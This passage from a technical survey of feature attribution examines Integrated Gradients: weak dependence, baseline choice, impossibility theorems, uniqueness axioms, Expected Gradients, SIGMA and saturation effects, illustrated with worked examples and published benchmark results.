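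If both inputs equal $t$, the straight path from the baseline runs along the diagonal. Up to $(1,1)$ the weights are 1 and 3, so the inputs receive attributions of 1 and 3. Beyond that point the weights are 3 and 1, which adds $3(t-1)$ and $t-1$. The IG map is therefore $(3t-2,\; t+2)$.

| Input | Output | Gradient | IG | Ranked first by IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1.5, 1.5)$ | 6 | $(3, 1)$ | $(2.5, 3.5)$ | $x_2$ |
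| $(2, 2)$ | 8 | $(3, 1)$ | $(4, 4)$ | tie |
| $(4, 4)$ | 16 | $(3, 1)$ | $(10, 6)$ | $x_1$ |

Every IG map in the table sums to the output, as completeness requires. But IG ranks $x_2$ first at $(1.5, 1.5)$, where a small increase in $x_1$ would raise the output three times as much as the same increase in $x_2$.

One might blame the function, which drops to 0 when only one input exceeds 1. No ReLU network can jump like that. But a small ReLU network can compute

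$$\tilde f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 3x_2 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1),$$

which has no jumps, agrees with $f$ on both linear pieces and has the same IG maps at all three points.

A different path would give the same attributions, because each term of $\tilde f$ involves only one input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that completeness and dummy together require a method to attribute the whole change in a one-input function to that input. With linearity, the attribution for $\tilde f$ then splits term by term, so at $(1.5, 1.5)$ it must be $(2.5, 3.5)$. The Shapley value gives the same result. To get a different attribution, we must move the baseline or give up an axiom. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness and dummy too restrictive and keep only linearity.

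### Weak dependence

Srinivas and Fleuret call a map weakly dependent on the input if it is the same at every point in a linear region, so that only the region's weights and constant determine it. The gradient is weakly dependent, since it is $(3,1)$ at all three points above, but IG is not.

Ordinary completeness is easily shown to conflict with weak dependence. A map that stays the same across a region has a fixed sum, but the output rises from 6 to 16 between the first point and the third. Srinivas and Fleuret prove a stronger result, using a looser idea of completeness. The map need not add up to anything, as long as some formula recovers the change in output from the maps at the input and the baseline and from the two points themselves. With $D$ inputs, a linear region has $D$ weights and a constant, which makes $D+1$ numbers, while a map has only $D$. Some regions with different weights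 or constants must therefore share a map, and no formula can recover both of their outputs from it. (This assumes that the map varies continuously with the weights and constant. Otherwise one entry could encode two numbers.)

The theorem holds only "in general" because the conflict can disappear if the model has no constants or if the input and baseline share a region. The printed two-piece function is an exception, since its constants are all zero and its gradient recovers the output at the three points as $3x_1 + x_2$. It therefore illustrates the conflict with ordinary completeness, but not the stronger theorem.

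Their solution attributes the output to the network's constants as well as its inputs. For $\tilde f$, this "full-gradient" consists of $(3, 1)$ for the inputs and $(-2, 2)$ for the constants inside the two ReLUs, at all three points. At $(1.5, 1.5)$, multiplying each input by its gradient and adding the constants gives the output, $4.5 + 1.5 - 2 + 2 = 6$. Adding each constant to the term for the input that feeds the same ReLU gives $4.5 - 2 = 2.5$ and $1.5 + 2 = 3.5$, which is the IG map. In this example, IG's ranking differs from the gradient's because IG merges these constants into the input scores.

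The full-gradient breaks implementation invariance, because an engineer can add a constant at one neuron and subtract it at a later one without changing the function. It also has too many terms to show as a picture. For images, Srinivas and Fleuret take absolute values, rescale them and sum over the layers to get a single map, FullGrad. They acknowledge that this map, like any other, cannot satisfy both properties.

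### The case for IG's answer

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn treat attributions as explaining how the output changed between the baseline and the input. On that reading, $x_2$ should rank first at $(1.5, 1.5)$, because the output rose by 6, of which 4 came before the path reached $(1,1)$, and $x_2$ contributed 3 of those 4.

In the continuous version, removing $x_1$ by setting it to 0 lowers the output by 2.5, and removing $x_2$ in the same way lowers it by 3.5. These drops equal IG's attributions, so IG's infidelity score for these removals is 0, while the gradient ranks the two inputs in the wrong order. If we instead raise each input separately by 0.1, the output rises by 0.3 for $x_1$ and by 0.1 for $x_2$, so IG ranks the inputs in the wrong order for these changes.

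So IG is correct about the whole change from the baseline, but it misleads a reader who wants to know the effect of a small change, such as a doctor who wonders whether a slightly larger lesion would change the grade. This defence of IG also requires the baseline to be a sensible point of comparison. In the example, $x_2$ ranks first because of the region around $(0,0)$. For a photograph and a black baseline, the corresponding region contains nearly black pictures, which may not have appeared in the classifier's training data.

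### Baselines in the same linear region

Since the conflict can disappear when the input and baseline share a region, one could choose the baseline accordingly. Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, propose this repair. Inside one region of a ReLU network the gradient is a constant $w$, and IG reduces to

$$A_i = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i).$$

For the two-piece function with baseline $(3,3)$, the map is $(3, 1)$ at $(4,4)$ and $(-4.5, -1.5)$ at $(1.5, 1.5)$, where both inputs are below the baseline. The credit for $x_1$ is three times the credit for $x_2$ in both cases, which matches the weights. Akhtar and Jalwana state that the ratio always matches the weights when the baseline is in the input's region. In fact, this requires both inputs to differ from the baseline by the same amount. The point $(1.4, 1.1)$ is also in the region, and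 from there the input $(1.5, 1.5)$ gets $(0.3, 0.4)$, so $x_2$ is first again. (They use a variant of the function with weights 4 and 1, and the IG scores they print for a zero baseline do not follow from it. The correct values are $(3, 4.5)$ at $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(13, 7)$ at $(4,4)$, which still show the reversal.)

They also state that path attribution with such a baseline satisfies both completeness and weak dependence. But the maps at $(4,4)$ and $(1.5,1.5)$ differ even though the region and the baseline are the same, so the maps do not satisfy Srinivas and Fleuret's definition of weak dependence. Only the factor $w$ is weakly dependent. Dividing the map by $x_i - x'_i$ isolates $w$, but $w$ is just the gradient, which we can compute without a baseline.

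A deep network has too many regions to list, so Akhtar and Jalwana search for an image whose logits almost equal those of the input, but in which every pixel differs from the input by at least a set amount. They start from a blurred copy of the input, adjust it step by step until the logits almost match, and push away any pixel that comes too close to its original value.

Two inputs can have the same output but lie in different regions. The continuous function $\tilde f$ equals 8 at both $(2,2)$ and $(3, \tfrac13)$, but the weights are $(3,1)$ at the first point and $(3,3)$ at the second. Such a coincidence is less likely when hundreds of logits have to match, and Akhtar and Jalwana claim only that their condition encourages similar weights.

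The bigger problem is that the attributions must add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, which the search has made almost zero. With two inputs, they must therefore be almost equal and opposite. At $(2,2)$, where the output is 8, the baselines $(1.5, 3.5)$ and $(2.2, 1.4)$ are equally suitable because both also have output 8, but the first gives attributions of $(1.5, -1.5)$ and the second gives $(-0.6, 0.6)$. In both cases the two attributions are equal in size, although the inputs have weights 3 and 1, and the choice of baseline decides which input counts as evidence for the class. In an image with thousands of pixels, the attributions can still differ in size, but the positive and negative ones must cancel almost completely, so the map no longer accounts for the classifier's high score.

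Such a baseline can also bring back the problem that IG was designed to fix. The one-input function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ is flat above 1, so at $x = 2$ with a baseline of 3, IG gives an attribution of 0, as a plain gradient map does.

Even so, the method scores well. Akhtar and Jalwana tested it on 2,500 labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. It raised the difference between insertion and deletion scores from IG's 0.371 to 0.531 on the classifier ResNet-50, and from 0.253 to 0.402 on VGG-16. With a black baseline, it reached only 0.381 and 0.255, so nearly all the gain comes from the new baseline. But ordinary IG achieved more than half the gain (0.465 and 0.339) when it started from a uniform image of the picture's average pixel value, and there is no reason to expect a uniform image to share a linear region with a photograph. The results are therefore stronger evidence against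 black baselines than for the theory of linear regions.

In *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (AAAI 2023), Yang, Akhtar and colleagues describe a related method that starts its paths from real photographs. They sort the training images into clusters with similar logits, then average IG over reference images from the input's own cluster. They acknowledge that linear regions are hard to find and use the clusters as an approximation. But a cluster need not lie within one region, and the path between two photographs may cross many. Their proof of weak dependence leaves out the factor $x - x'$, the part of the formula that varies within a region. Since images in a cluster have similar outputs, the output difference that attributions must sum to under completeness will usually be smaller here, too, than with a black baseline.

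### Questions that complete and linear maps cannot answer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalise the problem. Their paper, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2024, concerns a user who sees a feature's attribution and wants to know how the model responds when that feature moves by up to $\delta$ from its present value. The user has to choose between two descriptions, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Specificity is the chance of a correct choice when the first description is true, and sensitivity is the same chance for the second. Both refer to the least favourable model that fits the description. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for interpreting its attributions,

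$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 .$$

Tossing a coin achieves a sum of 1 without looking at the model.

For example, suppose a function has one input, with value 1 and baseline 0, and the user cares about values between 0.75 and 1.25.

| Model | Below 0.75 | From 0.75 to 1.25 | Output at 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | rises from 0 to 0.75 | rises with slope 1 | 1 | 1 |
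| Falling | rises from 0 to 1.25 | falls with slope $-1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Flat | rises from 0 to 1 | stays at 1 | 1 | 1 |

Completeness gives all three models an attribution of 1, so a user cannot tell from that number which model produced it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general result in the same way. For any two behaviours near the input and any attribution value, they change the models outside the window so that both models receive that value.

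The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the window and that the class of possible models includes the bent functions. A black baseline meets the first condition unless the pixel in question is nearly black. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second, but linear models do not, and for linear models IG answers the user's question correctly. The theorem also assumes the same baseline for every model, so it does not directly cover baselines that a user searches for separately on each model, as Akhtar and Jalwana do.

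This affects two common uses of attribution maps. In recourse, a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better result, but a positive attribution does not show that increasing the feature would increase the score. In the search for spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray, a zero attribution does not show that the model ignores the feature. By the dummy axiom, a nonzero attribution does show that the model depends on the feature somewhere, though perhaps only far from the input.

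Bilodeau and colleagues also argue from their result that a complete and linear method cannot even come close to weak dependence, because if it did, a user could learn something about the local weights from its maps and do better than guessing.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may produce better-behaved models. To check this, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested the two uses above, moving each feature by up to 10% of its range. IG and SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on the three image datasets every method was close to guessing. The image tests moved one pixel at a time, so they are weaker evidence about the usual way people read a map, which is to look at whole highlighted regions.

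Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can be used to determine whether a model is sensitive to a feature if the window is small enough. How small depends on the model, because a function can be flat at the input and have a bump right beside it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that if all we know is that the model is differentiable, its gradient at one point rules out no pattern of predictions on any finite sample of other points. The gradient becomes informative if we also know a limit on how fast it can change. Their results are for tabular data, but they suggest a general remedy of publishing evidence of the model's smoothness along with the explanation.

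Other impossibility theorems start from different assumptions:

- Fokkema et al. (2023) prove that no method that returns a single attribution can always point towards a useful change and also remain stable when the input changes slightly. IG is among their counterexamples. One way out is to return a set of attributions.
- *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a proof that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. The remedy it proposes is to score groups of features.
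- *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns features that are nearly copies of one another, when several equally good models rank them differently. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. Averaging over many models treats such features equally, but gives up completeness within the group.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing the model directly. They estimate that a test using about 20,000 runs of the model would detect sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, if the model's output cannot change too steeply. Swapping the laterality markers in the COVID-19 audit described earlier was a direct test of this kind.

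### What the corrected uniqueness claims settle

If the axioms singled out IG, its defenders could argue that any reasonable method would share its odd answers. The original paper misapplied a theorem about cost sharing when it claimed that only path methods (those using paths on which no input reverses direction, and averages of such methods) satisfy the four axioms other than symmetry. Lundstrom and colleagues refuted the claim with a path on which an input reverses direction.

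The product $x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, shows how this works. Suppose the path goes right to $(1,0)$, up to $(1,1)$, left to $(0,1)$, down to $(0,0)$, and then right and up again. Each upward segment adds 1 to the attribution of $x_2$, because $x_1$ is 1 there. The leftward segment subtracts 1 from the attribution of $x_1$, because $x_2$ is 1 there. The other segments add nothing. The resulting map is $(-1, 2)$, which sums to 1 and satisfies all four axioms. But no path without reversals, or average of such paths, could give $x_1$ a negative attribution, because the output never falls when $x_1$ rises.

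Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom against negative credit, which excludes this path. They left open whether, without that axiom, every method that satisfies the original four axioms is at least an average of paths of some kind. They also found that two other uniqueness proofs, both from 2020, had misapplied cost-sharing theorems in the same way.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later found several sets of axioms that do single out IG. One set replaces the assumption of a path with symmetric monotonicity. Under this axiom, if the output is at least as sensitive to one input as to another everywhere between the baseline and the point being explained, the first input must get at least as much credit per unit of change. Another set specifies how to divide credit for a product of powers. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ with a zero baseline, IG gives $x_1$ a share of $\tfrac{100}{101}$, while the Shapley value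 gives each input half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any one method is best for every purpose and suggest using IG where its distinctive axioms suit the application.

These results matter when inputs interact, because different paths give different attributions only in that case. The inputs of the continuous two-piece function do not interact, so its map $(2.5, 3.5)$ follows from completeness, dummy, linearity and the baseline $(0,0)$, whether or not IG is unique. Symmetric monotonicity does not rank the two inputs, since the output is more sensitive to $x_2$ when the inputs are below 1 and to $x_1$ when they are above 1.

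## A black reference image that hides black pixels

Akhtar and Jalwana's tests showed that IG scores much better when its path starts from a picture's average pixel value instead of from black. One weakness of black is visible in the formula. The attribution of a pixel is the product

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\times(\text{average gradient for pixel } i \text{ along the path}).$$

If the pixel has the same value in the input and the baseline, the first factor is zero, so its attribution is also zero, however strongly the score depends on it.

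### Zero credit for the baseline colour

Let 0 stand for black and 1 for white, and take a model that responds to a dark pixel beside a bright one:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_2(1 - x_1).$$

At the input $(0, 1)$ the score is 1. Turning the first pixel white or the second pixel black would lower the score to 0, so the two pixels matter equally. With a black baseline, the first pixel stays at 0 along the whole path, and IG returns $(0, 1)$. With a white baseline, the second pixel stays at 1, and IG returns $(1, 0)$. Both maps satisfy completeness because the score is 0 at both baselines.

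The same thing happens in photographs. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) shows an attribution map for a photograph of a black beetle in which bright background pixels get credit but the centre of the beetle does not. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) reports that IG gave no credit to the black parts of a killer whale, although the network had classified the picture correctly with high confidence.

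A black baseline also reduces the attribution given to nearly black pixels. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, point out that on the usual scale from 0 to 255, white pixels differ from a black baseline by close to 255 and dark ones by very little. If two pixels have the same average gradient, one with brightness 200 gets twenty times the attribution of one with brightness 10.

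Tests that remove pixels by painting them black, as Quantus does by default for MuFidelity and the infidelity score, cannot detect this fault. Painting a black pixel black leaves the image unchanged, so the classifier's score does not drop, which is consistent with the map's attribution of zero to that pixel.

Whether a zero attribution is wrong depends on what the reader wants to know. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended black because it represents the absence of objects and gives a score near zero, and a missing feature should get no credit. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) accepts any baseline, because a map only explains the difference between two images, but still prefers the all-zero image as the closest to how people and models perceive pictures. On this view the map of the beetle is correct, since the beetle's centre does not differ from a black picture,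 but the map does not show whether the network used the beetle's body. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on such assumptions, and they ask researchers to report the reference along with the map.

### What other hand-picked baselines hide

Kapishnikov and colleagues combine maps from a black and a white baseline. For the two-pixel model, averaging the two maps gives the correct attribution, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. But in a linear model with weights $w_i$, the average is $w_i(x_i - \tfrac12)$, so black and white pixels get credit while mid-grey ones get none.

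Sturmfels and colleagues also tried a blurred copy of the picture, random noise, and a "maximum distance" image as baselines. In the maximum distance image, each pixel is set to whichever end of the brightness range is farther from its original value. The table also shows the map each baseline would give for the two-pixel model at $(0, 1)$, assuming blurring turns both pixels mid-grey.

| Baseline | Map for the two-pixel model | Pixels that get little or no credit |
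|---|---|---|
| Black | $(0, 1)$ | Black ones |
| White | $(1, 0)$ | White ones |
| Black and white, averaged | $(0.5, 0.5)$ | Mid-grey ones, if the model is linear |
| Blurred copy | $(0.375, 0.375)$ | Those that resemble their neighbours |
| Uniform noise, one draw | Depends on the draw | Those that the noise happens to match |
| Maximum distance | $(0.5, 0.5)$ | None because of their colour |

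A blurred copy of the image is close to what people mean by missing information, but using it as the reference gives more credit to edges and fine texture. The middle of a large black beetle stays black after moderate blurring, so it would still get almost no credit.

With uniform noise, the pixels that lose credit are random. For most input values, about one draw in ten differs from the input by less than 5% of the brightness range. Sturmfels and colleagues also tried Gaussian noise centred on the picture, which has the same weakness and requires a choice of noise level.

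The maximum-distance image differs from the photograph at every pixel, but it is a crude negative of it, so it contains much of the information a baseline is supposed to lack.

To compare the baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified pictures by each baseline's map. They replaced the top pixels with an average or blurred value and recorded how far the score fell. Uniform noise and baselines drawn from the training images beat most of the others. The blurred baseline did as well as these when the test also blurred pixels, so its result may partly reflect that match. In a second experiment, they replaced a box around the centre of mass of each map. All the baselines then did about equally well and only slightly better than random maps, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph. They do not name a best baseline.

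They also warn against choosing by eye. In one experiment they altered a set of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. The network relied heavily on the corner, but the maps that correctly highlighted it looked less sensible than those from an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. IG with a black baseline would also fail on the 0s in this dataset. Their corner is black, so IG would give it no credit even if the network used it to recognise the digit.

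More recent comparisons do not settle the choice either. On 500 ImageNet photographs and the classifier ResNet-18, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports the difference between insertion and deletion scores for three baselines:

| Path | Zero image | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Coarse structure first, fine detail later | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

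Of the three baselines, the blurred copy is the best for IG and the worst for the other path, so their ranking depends on the path.

Myana and colleagues tested twelve baselines with their own variant of IG and found that the baselines' effects varied across networks with no consistent pattern. On the network EVA-02, a baseline made by shuffling blocks of the picture scored best of the twelve on a measure of how quickly accuracy recovers as pixels return. It also had the worst deletion score, 0.659 against 0.537 for a zero image.

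### Adding a constant to every picture

A baseline can also change its meaning when the pictures are merely stored differently. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built a test from this. Take a linear model $F(x) = w\cdot x + b$ and add the same list of numbers $m$ to every picture. To compensate, subtract $w\cdot m$ from the constant $b$, which gives a second model

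$$G(z) = w\cdot z + b - w\cdot m .$$

Then $G(x+m) = F(x)$ for every picture, and both models have the gradient $w$. If the baseline is a list of zeros in both cases, the attributions are

$$\mathrm{IG}_i^{F}(x) = w_i x_i, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_i^{G}(x+m) = w_i(x_i + m_i).$$

Each pixel's credit has changed by $w_i m_i$, although the two models treat every picture identically.

For example, let $F(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 - x_2$, and let the picture be a white pixel beside a black one, $(1, 0)$. The score is 2 and the map is $(2, 0)$. If we subtract 1 from every value, black becomes $-1$, white becomes 0, and the equivalent model is $G(z_1, z_2) = 2z_1 - z_2 + 1$. The same picture is now $(0, -1)$ and still scores 2, but its map is $(0, 1)$. The credit has moved from the white pixel to the black one because the all-zero reference image was black before the shift and is white after it.

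In a linear model with no zero weights, setting the shift to $m_i = s_i/w_i - x_i$ produces any chosen map $s$ for a given picture. Kindermans and colleagues applied the same idea to a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons, which classified handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. They calculated a shift that would put a drawing of a cat into the map, and limited it to ±0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The IG map of the digit then showed a cat.

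A constant shift $m$ leaves the IG map unchanged if the baseline shifts with the images, because $(x+m)-(x'+m) = x - x'$. Kindermans and colleagues define a black image as one filled with the lowest value in the dataset. If every pixel shifts by $-1$, that value also shifts by $-1$, and the map stays the same. But when they added a checkerboard or the cat, the recomputed baseline was still a uniform image, and the map changed. In the original encoding, that baseline is a uniform image minus the pattern, so with the checkerboard, IG was comparing the digit with an inverted checkerboard. A blurred copy of the input also works as a baseline if the shift is uniform, but not if it is a fine checkerboard, because blurring smooths the pattern away. Baselines drawn from the shifted training images keep the map unchanged for every constant shift.

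Both maps in the two-pixel example are defensible, since one explains a difference from black and the other a difference from white. Reporting the baseline as "zero" without checking which image that is would be a mistake. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data first, which can undo a particular shift, but they don't regard this as a general solution.

### Averaging over the training images

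Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced Expected Gradients, the method that DeGrave and colleagues used on chest X-rays. With $D$ standing for the training set, its formula is

$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

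To compute it, one repeatedly draws a training image and a random point on the straight line from that image to the input, evaluates the expression in brackets at that point, and averages the results. The attributions add up to the input's score minus the average score of the training images.

A black pixel can now get credit because most training images have a different value in that position. In the two-pixel model, if the training images contain every combination of brightnesses equally often, the map at $(0, 1)$ is $(0.375, 0.375)$.

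Averaging over reference images can still leave a pixel with no credit. For a linear model, Expected Gradients gives pixel $i$ the credit $w_i(x_i - \bar x_i)$, where $w_i$ is the pixel's weight and $\bar x_i$ is its average over the training set, so a pixel with average brightness gets zero. In a nonlinear model, such a pixel can get credit because the gradient varies from path to path. But a pixel that is black in every training image, as corner pixels usually are in images of handwritten digits, gets zero under any model whenever it is black in the input.

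Erion and colleagues compared the method with IG on 18 benchmarks with synthetic data, and it scored higher on 17. They report a $p$-value of $7.2\times10^{-5}$, but the test treats the benchmarks as independent when they are variations on one procedure, which keeps or removes the highest-ranked features and fills the gaps in three ways. Most of the margins were small, such as 3.731 against 3.667. The benchmarks did not use images, so they provide little evidence about black pixels.

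The method needs more computation and access to the training images, which an outside auditor may not have. Sturmfels and colleagues found that, with the same number of samples, its attributions were further from satisfying completeness than IG's. Erion and colleagues also use the method during training, to penalise maps with unwanted properties. They find that one random reference per picture is enough there, because the errors average out over many steps. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) disputes this, reporting that a single reference gives worse attributions and makes the penalties less effective.

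The choice of reference images affects what the map explains. If many references belong to the same class as the input, the typical features they share with it get less credit. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which concerns microscope slides of tissue, therefore compares slides containing tumours only with slides that have none. That suits a pathologist who asks what distinguishes the tumour from healthy tissue, but someone has to pick the opposite class, which is harder with a thousand ImageNet labels. Yang and colleagues add that Expected Gradients often gives too much credit to irrelevant background. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* proposes averaging over random noise instead of training images, which still requires choosing the kind of noise.

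Sturmfels and colleagues ask of all such averages, "Have we simply postponed the problem?" To a large extent we have, because the user now chooses a collection of images instead of a single one. The training set is at least a less arbitrary choice than a colour, since it contains the kind of image the network learned from.

### A path without a user-defined baseline

Henry, Ruget and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, try to do without a baseline. Their method, SIGMA, starts at the input and changes it until the network loses confidence in its prediction:

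1. Make two altered copies of the picture, one by adding a random pattern that moves each pixel slightly up or down, and the other by subtracting it.
2. Compare the network's confidence in the two copies to estimate which direction lowers it, and take a small step that way.
3. Compute the gradient at the new picture and rescale it so that its entries add up to the confidence lost in that step.
4. Repeat until the confidence is below 1%, then add up the rescaled gradients.

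If $z_0$ is the input, $z_k$ the picture after step $k$, and $g_{k,i}$ the gradient for pixel $i$ at $z_k$, the attribution is

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{g_{k,i}}{\sum_j g_{k,j}}\,\big(F(z_{k-1}) - F(z_k)\big).$$

SIGMA omits the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so a black pixel can get credit. It also passes the constant-shift test if both runs use the same random patterns, because the shift changes neither the scores nor the gradients.

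The rescaling causes a different problem. In the two-pixel model at $(0, 1)$, every random pattern moves both pixels by the same amount, so the first step that lowers the score leads to a point $(h, 1-h)$. The components of the gradient there, $(-(1-h),\, 1-h)$, add up to zero, so the formula divides by zero. The gradients of a real photograph will rarely cancel exactly, but if they nearly cancel, that step contributes very large values. If their sum is negative, the rescaling reverses every sign in the step. Completeness holds only because of the rescaling, so it is not evidence that the credit went to the right pixels. The formula also ignores how far each pixel moved, so SIGMA does not compute the path integral that defines the other methods.

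Henry and colleagues compared SIGMA with IG. They ran IG with a black baseline and 200 steps, and averaged SIGMA over seven random paths. Each result in the table comes from 1,000 images, and higher is better. "Confidence recovery" is the area under the curve of the network's confidence as pixels return in order of attribution. "Overlap" compares the map with a region that experts marked, and "peak inside" is the share of maps whose highest value lies in that region.

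| Images and network | Measure | IG | SIGMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | Confidence recovery | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | Confidence recovery | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | Confidence recovery | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | Confidence recovery | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Lung scans, MobileNetV2 | Confidence recovery | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Lung scans, MobileNetV2 | Overlap | 0.23 | 0.20 |
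| Lung scans, MobileNetV2 | Peak inside | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Luggage X-rays, InceptionV3 | Confidence recovery | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Luggage X-rays, InceptionV3 | Overlap | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Luggage X-rays, InceptionV3 | Peak inside | 0.23 | 0.58 |

A black baseline would explain the results on both kinds of scan. A lung nodule is usually a bright spot on dark tissue, so IG's bias toward bright pixels helps it find the nodule. In luggage X-rays, metal objects are dark and the background is typically white, so the same bias favors the background over the objects. Henry and colleagues do not test this explanation or run IG with any other baseline, although a blurred copy nearly doubled IG's score in the comparison above. SIGMA's lead on ImageNet may therefore be due as much to IG's black baseline as to SIGMA's path.

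SIGMA replaces the baseline with other settings: the 1% threshold, the sizes of the random pattern and the steps, and the number of paths. According to the supplement to *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, stopping too early gives sparse, incomplete maps, but the maps change little across a wide range of pattern and step sizes. The evidence is mostly a visual comparison of maps for a few pictures. The supplement also acknowledges that two interchangeable pixels are guaranteed equal credit only if they receive identical random changes, which independent draws do not provide. Its timings conflict. One table gives 39.75 seconds for a single SIGMA path on an ImageNet picture and 5.25 seconds for IG, but the text gives 27 seconds for seven paths and 42 seconds for IG.

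The user no longer picks a reference picture, but every path still ends at one. For a photograph of a goldfish, the paths ended at noisy pictures that a person would still recognise as a goldfish, but that the network classified as a loggerhead turtle, a tiger shark or a hammerhead. Sundararajan and colleagues had advised against such baselines, because a picture altered to fool the network can introduce artefacts into the map. SIGMA does not subtract the end point from the input, but it collects gradients along the path to it. Its map may therefore show which pixels are easiest to exploit with noise, which need not be the ones that made the network recognise a goldfish.

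## Gradients collected where the classifier's output barely moves

The choice of baseline affects the first factor in the IG formula, the distance each pixel moves. The second factor, the average gradient, causes a different problem. A photograph's score often gets close to its final value early on the path, while the picture is still faint, and then levels off. The level stretch might seem to add nothing to the map. But a level score only means that

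$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} \approx 0,$$

so the terms for different pixels cancel. Each term can still be large, and IG adds it to its own pixel's attribution.

For example, take

$$F(x_1,x_2,x_3) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-4x_1) + 0.8x_2 - 0.8x_3$$

with a black baseline and the input $(1,1,1)$. On the straight path the score rises from 0 to 1 in the first quarter and then stays at 1. IG returns $(1, 0.8, -0.8)$. The first pixel gets all its credit in the first quarter, but the other two get three quarters of theirs on the level stretch.

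Here that is justified, since blanking the second pixel lowers the score by 0.8 and blanking the third raises it by 0.8. Gradients in a deep network are less reliable. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues followed one photograph along the path and found that the score hardly changed after $\alpha = 0.3$, while the gradient stayed large. They attribute this to some pictures very close to the path that have much higher or lower scores, which make the score steep in directions that the path does not take. Gradients at different steps tend to resemble each other, so these stray gradients add up over many steps instead of cancelling. Pixels unrelated to the object then get positive and negative attributions, which look like speckle on the map.

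### How much of the map comes from the level stretch

In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on 2,500 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they split the IG integral into an early map and a late map at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its total rise. They used a zero baseline and 200 steps. To test each map, they removed pixels in two separate runs, one starting with the highest-ranked and the other with the lowest-ranked, and took the area between the two score curves, which is larger when the ranking is better.

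| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position of the split on the path | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Size of the late map relative to the early map | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Area between curves, early map | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Area between curves, full IG | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Area between curves, late map | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |

The late map accounts for only a tenth of the rise in score, yet it is about twice the size of the early one because it covers more of the path, though its individual gradients are smaller. Even when the split came at 99% of the rise, the late map was larger on Inception-v3 and ResNet-50. The late map also ranked pixels much worse than the early one. The early map alone beat full IG on all three networks, and its max-sensitivity was 5% to 16% lower.

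Miglani and colleagues therefore suggest comparing IG with the early map when the score levels off. But the early map explains a faded version of the photograph rather than the original. If the split is at 0.28, it is exactly the ordinary IG map of the photograph faded to 28% of its contrast. In the three-pixel example, a split at the end of the rise gives $(1, 0.2, -0.2)$, which understates by a factor of four the effect of blanking either of the last two pixels.

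They attributed the logit. Attributing the probability $p$ instead can shrink the gradients collected where the output barely moves, but only when the network is nearly certain there. This is because the gradient of $p$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$.

Instead of cutting the path, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, multiply each gradient by the slope of the score at that point, $dF/d\alpha$. Level stretches then count for almost nothing. They state that the method, IDG, keeps IG's axioms, but it breaks completeness, because its attributions add up to

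$$\int_0^1 \left(\frac{dF}{d\alpha}\right)^2 d\alpha .$$

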